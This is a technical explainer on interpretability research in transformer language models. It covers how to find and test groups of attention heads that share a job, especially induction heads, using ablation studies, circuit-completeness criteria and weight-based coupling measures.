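Learned decompositions don't assume that each head is a unit, but they introduce their own errors. The narrow heads that He and colleagues trained leave about 11% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained, and most of them are inactive. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the output of GPT-2 small's layer 5 with their autoencoder's reconstruction, they recovered 85% of the prediction performance that the model loses without that layer's output. What these methods fail to capture could include some of the shared computations researchers hope to find.

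Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the model on only the pieces that their method marks as important. The model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after using only 8% to 12% of its training compute. A long enough search also found combinations of pieces marked as unimportant whose removal changed the model's predictions drastically.

These methods can also divide an operation too finely. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different token, in the small models they studied. Each feature in their autoencoders, the multi-token transcoder and the narrow-head method can write in only one direction, so general copying has to appear as many separate features. Luger and colleagues suggest that it may be better to treat such a group as one behaviour. We therefore cannot determine how many induction mechanisms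 a model has by counting either features or heads.

Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would take a head like the one that handles years, words and line breaks, and look for weights for three new heads that each do one of these jobs. They would then check whether the three together reproduce the original head's output.

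## How can all the heads that share one job be found and tested?

The most reliable approach is to remove the heads already known to do the job, look for others that can still do it, and check whether the final list explains what the model loses when more heads are removed. Attention scores and weights can suggest candidates, but they cannot show that a list is complete. Removing groups of heads has narrowed down where induction happens in several models, though in one of them only to about two fifths of the heads.

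### A test for missing heads

A circuit is a proposed set of components that performs a task. To test one, Wang and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit $C$ with its average output and measure the remaining performance, $F(C)$. The circuit is *faithful* if $F(C)$ is close to the full model's performance, $F(M)$. It is *complete* if the two also stay close when the same heads are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

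$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$.

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either one is enough for full performance. A researcher finds A and proposes it as the whole circuit.

| Heads removed | Performance of the proposed circuit | Performance of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the faithfulness test, which the circuit passes. The second row shows that the circuit is incomplete, because the full model still has B.

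If the heads add their contributions instead, the result depends on the performance measure. When the logit margin is large, keeping only head A barely lowers the probability of the correct token, so the circuit looks faithful. But A supplies only part of that margin, so measuring faithfulness on logits would show that something is missing.

A list of every head in the model would pass both tests, so Wang and colleagues add a third criterion, *minimality*. Each head on the list must make a difference when some set of the others is removed. Head A therefore passes even if it matters only when head B is missing.

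Their own circuit for the name task has 26 heads and comes within 13% of the full model's score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within about 3%, but it failed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The larger circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one, in which they chose heads to remove one at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the full model as large as possible. The worst sets produced a difference of 87% of the model's original score, and most of them mixed heads from several classes with no clear interpretation. An exhaustive test was impossible because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

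### Why automated searches miss parallel heads

Most automated searches start with a normal run and corrupt one connection at a time, using values from a text with a different answer. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this noising and compare it with denoising, which starts with a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time.

| How two parts combine | Corrupt one part | Restore one part |
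|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Little change | Large gain |
| Both are necessary | Large loss | Little change |
| Contributions add | Some loss | Some gain |

Noising therefore misses parts that can replace each other, but how many it misses depends on the search method. A greedy method such as ACDC tests connections in turn and removes those that seem unnecessary. Removing the first of two interchangeable parts makes the second essential, so ACDC keeps whichever it tests last. Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep, also tends to find only one of the two. Edge attribution patching can miss both, because it estimates every effect from gradients in the intact model, where neither part seems to matter.

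Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in all three methods and tested the combined versions on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model more than removing same-sized circuits found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less. The circuits also varied less between runs. On the name task, connections that could replace each other came almost entirely from components with the same function.

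The labels need some care because the researchers checked them by measuring changes in output probabilities, and additive heads with a large margin can look interchangeable on that measure. The researchers also note that the combined circuits are no more faithful than the old ones, so the benefit is mainly a better account of how the parts relate.

Gong and colleagues start from a set of known heads. Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, measures the effect of removing each remaining head, both in the intact model and with the known set already removed. It ranks these heads by how much their effect grew. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of heads, whereas testing every combination would be impractical.

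With the three name movers as the known set, the method ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Measuring the change in each head's direct effect on the answer did slightly better than the first method, at 97%, but researchers had originally identified the backups in much the same way.

When the name movers were removed, the gap between the incomplete circuit's response and the full model's was 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads to the circuit reduced the gap to 0.24. Choosing heads simply by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18. But removing those heads had quite different effects from removing the known backups, so a circuit can match the model on one removal without containing the right heads.

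Conditional co-ablation can't detect redundant heads that only add their contributions to the logits, because their effects don't grow when other heads are ablated. It would therefore miss most of the redundancy in the small network with eight induction heads. Measuring direct effects in the intact model is a better way to find these duplicates.

### Grouping heads by their weights

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* looks for groups without choosing a task in advance. It measures how well the directions one component writes to match the directions a later component reads from. If $W$ is the writer's matrix and $R$ the reader's, their *coupling coefficient* is

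$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1. If a head writes equally strongly in two perpendicular directions and a later head reads only one of them, $C^2$ is one half. For randomly oriented matrices, $C^2$ averages one divided by the width of the residual stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

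Each pair of heads has three coefficients, because the earlier head can influence the later one's queries, its keys or the information it copies. Nearly half of the coefficients in GPT-2 small are well above chance, so the study uses a stricter standard. It compares each coefficient with others of the same type from pairs the same number of layers apart, and keeps 1,051 of 28,512 possible links. A standard algorithm then divides the linked heads into groups with more links within them than chance would produce.

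This gives five groups of 19 to 38 heads. One group of 30 contains all five of the model's top-scoring induction heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10), and they stayed together in all ten runs of the algorithm. Random grouping would put all five in the same group only about once in 440 attempts. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, has the strongest coupling to the keys of each of the five.

However, the links do not show that two heads do the same job, because each link joins one head to a later head that reads its output. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are in the same layer, so they cannot be linked directly. They can end up in the same group only through links to other heads, such as a shared source like 4.11. The weights also don't identify which group performs induction. The study's choice of group relied on induction heads already known from their behaviour.

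The links also depend on how researchers measure a match. The coupling coefficient gives more weight to directions that a head reads or writes strongly, so a few of them can dominate. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* removes this weighting and compares only the directions. For two heads that each use an $m$-dimensional subspace, the measure is

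$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces. If the subspaces share ten dimensions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is 10. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small, it would average $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the projection kernel and a version of the coupling coefficient agree well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19. These pairs are the most likely to become links in a map of the heads, so a map based on the projection kernel could group the heads differently from one based on the coupling coefficient. In a two-layer model, the projection kernel linked both of the top previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while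 the older measure clearly linked only one.

The projection kernel can also compare what two heads read, even if they are in the same layer, so it is better suited to finding possible duplicates. But it gives full weight to directions that a head barely uses. Low overlap also does not rule out a shared job. In the four-layer model discussed earlier, heads that shared a previous-token mechanism copied from subspaces that overlapped no more than expected by chance.

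### What group ablations show

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* tests the 30-head group by giving GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The *induction gain* is the model's average loss on the original tokens minus its average loss on the copy. The study mean-ablates the heads and measures how much of the gain disappears. Each control removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

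| Heads removed | Number | Gain lost | Most damaging of five controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Remaining 24 members | 24 | 13.5% | 36.1% |
| Head 4.11 and the remaining 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 3.5% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 4.9% |

The clearest sign of redundancy here is between 4.11 and the other 24 heads in its group, rather than among the induction heads. Removing 4.11 alone does almost nothing, and removing the other 24 does less damage than one of their random controls. Removing all 25 does 57.5 points more damage than the two separate removals combined. We would expect this if some of the 24 can supply the previous-token information when 4.11 is missing. Removing 4.11 together with each of the 24 in turn might show which ones.

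The study repeated the test in five other models.

| Model | Heads in group | Top five removed | Whole group removed | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
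| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium provides the strongest evidence that a short list of top-scoring heads can miss most of the heads involved in a job. Its top five heads barely matter on their own, but the full group of 47 is essential, while randomly chosen heads are not. This result does not show how many of the other 42 perform induction, because the group also includes heads that pass information to the induction heads.

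The GPT-Neo result is not useful evidence, as the study acknowledges, because removing random heads does nearly as much damage. The GPT-2 large result is hard to interpret because removing its group of heads damages much more than induction. The loss on ordinary text rises by 4.8 nats (the natural-logarithm units used for loss), which means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 120 times lower on average. In GPT-2 small, the rise is only 0.51 nats, a factor of about 1.7.

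In Pythia 2.8B, the group contains 43% of all heads, and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. A control with the same number of heads in each layer therefore has to include 222 members of the group, and removing it destroys 90.5% of the gain. Not every large set of heads has this effect, since removing 443 of the 581 heads outside the group reduces the gain by only 2.9%. Nearly everything induction depends on must therefore be inside the group.

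But the group may also contain hundreds of heads that induction does not need. Removing about half of the group, along with other heads, destroyed most of the gain. The group therefore narrows the search but does not identify the heads that share the job. A minimality test could shrink it by turning heads back on in batches and checking which ones restore copying.

### Deleting a shared channel

The same study also tried removing directions from the residual stream instead of heads. It found the ten directions that the heads, embedding and unembedding collectively use most, then chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. If the columns of $V$ are these two perpendicular directions, each of length one, the deletion replaces the residual stream $x$ with

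$$x - VV^{\top}x$$

before every layer and before the unembedding. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, this destroyed 82% to 96% of the induction gain. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%.

However, the models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss on it rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. When the rise is added to their original loss, the Pythia models were doing about as badly as guessing, or worse, so it is not surprising that they also stopped copying.

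According to the study, the deletion harms predictions on the second copy much more than on the first. But the first copy consists of random tokens that no model can predict, so loss there is a poor measure of general damage. The deletion's effect is more selective in GPT-2. In GPT-2 large, it removed 81.8% of the gain and raised ordinary loss by 1.3 nats, while deleting the two main directions of variation in the model's activity removed 86.6% and raised ordinary loss by 3.4 nats.

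Even a selective deletion would not reveal which heads share a job, because it changes the input to every layer. At best, it identifies a channel that the induction circuit depends on, but heads could use that channel whether they work in parallel or in series.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

In larger models, researchers usually remove the heads with the highest induction scores and then test few-shot learning, where the prompt includes worked examples of a task. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* did this in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt contains ten labelled letter sequences and the model has to decide whether a new one repeats, as in "X H X H", so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

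| Accuracy | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Top 3% removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% removed, same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 3% kept, induction attention blocked | 58.7% | 61.2% |

In Llama-3-8B, removing about ten of its 1,024 heads eliminates most of the benefit of the examples. The last row tests whether these heads matter because they perform induction. The researchers left the heads in place but prevented them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same kind, such as labels or line breaks. In InternLM2-20B, this did more harm than removing the heads. This may be because a removed head contributes its average output, while a blocked head attends elsewhere and copies the wrong information.

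*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Yin and Steinhardt, challenges the idea that induction heads drive few-shot learning in general. They tested 12 models on 19 language tasks and found that the effect of removing induction heads came mostly from heads that also act as function-vector heads, which represent the task itself. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did considerable damage.

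The two studies tested different abilities, so both results can be right. Matching earlier tokens may matter more for recognising arbitrary letter patterns than for giving a capital city or an antonym. The induction ablation also spared function-vector heads, some of which may still perform induction. The results therefore show that few-shot learning can continue without the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed, but not without any induction at all.

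*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same broad pattern in three more models. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads took away more of the benefit of a long context. The importance of induction heads also depended on how the model was built and trained. They mattered more in a model that gained layers during training and in one that ran the same layers repeatedly than in an ordinary model.

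Removing heads in steps reveals more than removing many at once. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, removing one induction head barely affected pattern recognition, while removing more than three effectively disabled it. The decline was more gradual in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, which measured the probability of the correct next token after a repeated word. In an instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, that probability was 4.3% with one head removed, 3.3% with 50 and 1.4% with 100. Removing heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from the whole model.

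Even a long list of induction heads can be incomplete. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed every head it had classed as an induction head. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, but a 3-billion-parameter model still did somewhat better than chance. Either some heads fell below the threshold for the list, or the larger model had another way to do the task.

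### A worked order of tests

Suppose we want to know whether head 5.5 in GPT-2 small has duplicates. The steps below start with measurements that take little compute and leave the large ablations until we have a list of heads to test.

1. Define the job and choose measures. Head 5.5 responds to one-token matches and head 5.1 mostly to longer ones, so the test texts should include both. The main measure should be the correct token's logit margin, with loss on ordinary text as a check for general damage. A difference between two losses is not enough by itself. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads seemed to *improve* in-context learning, partly because worse ordinary predictions left more for the context to add.

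2. Make a generous list of candidates. Measure the attention of all 144 heads to the induction target on each kind of text, and their direct effects on the correct logit. Additive duplicates should show up here, while the model is intact. Weight-based measures can add the heads that supply 5.5, such as 4.11.

3. Remove 5.5, let the later layers recompute with normalisation held fixed, and check for self-repair by comparing the fall in the margin with the head's direct effect.

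4. Look for heads that the intact model hides. With 5.5 still removed, remove each other head in turn and see whose effect has grown. Then remove all the candidates and restore them one at a time. The first test finds heads that become important only when 5.5 is missing, and the second finds heads that can do the job alone.

5. Remove the candidates cumulatively, from strongest to weakest and then in other orders. For comparison, remove random heads from the same layers that are not on the list. If the margin falls by each head's direct effect whatever the order, the heads are additive. If it stays high until the last few heads are gone, they can replace each other. If copying survives the whole list, something is missing from it.

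6. Test the list for completeness, with the previous-token heads included in the circuit because induction heads cannot work without them. Five candidates have only 32 subsets and ten have 1,024, so it is practical to test them all. Thirty have more than a billion, which calls for a search for the worst cases like the one that exposed the gaps in the name-task circuit. Finally, drop any head that makes no difference in any of the subsets tested.

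If the other heads can replace 5.5 on long matches but not on one-token matches, it has duplicates for only part of its job.
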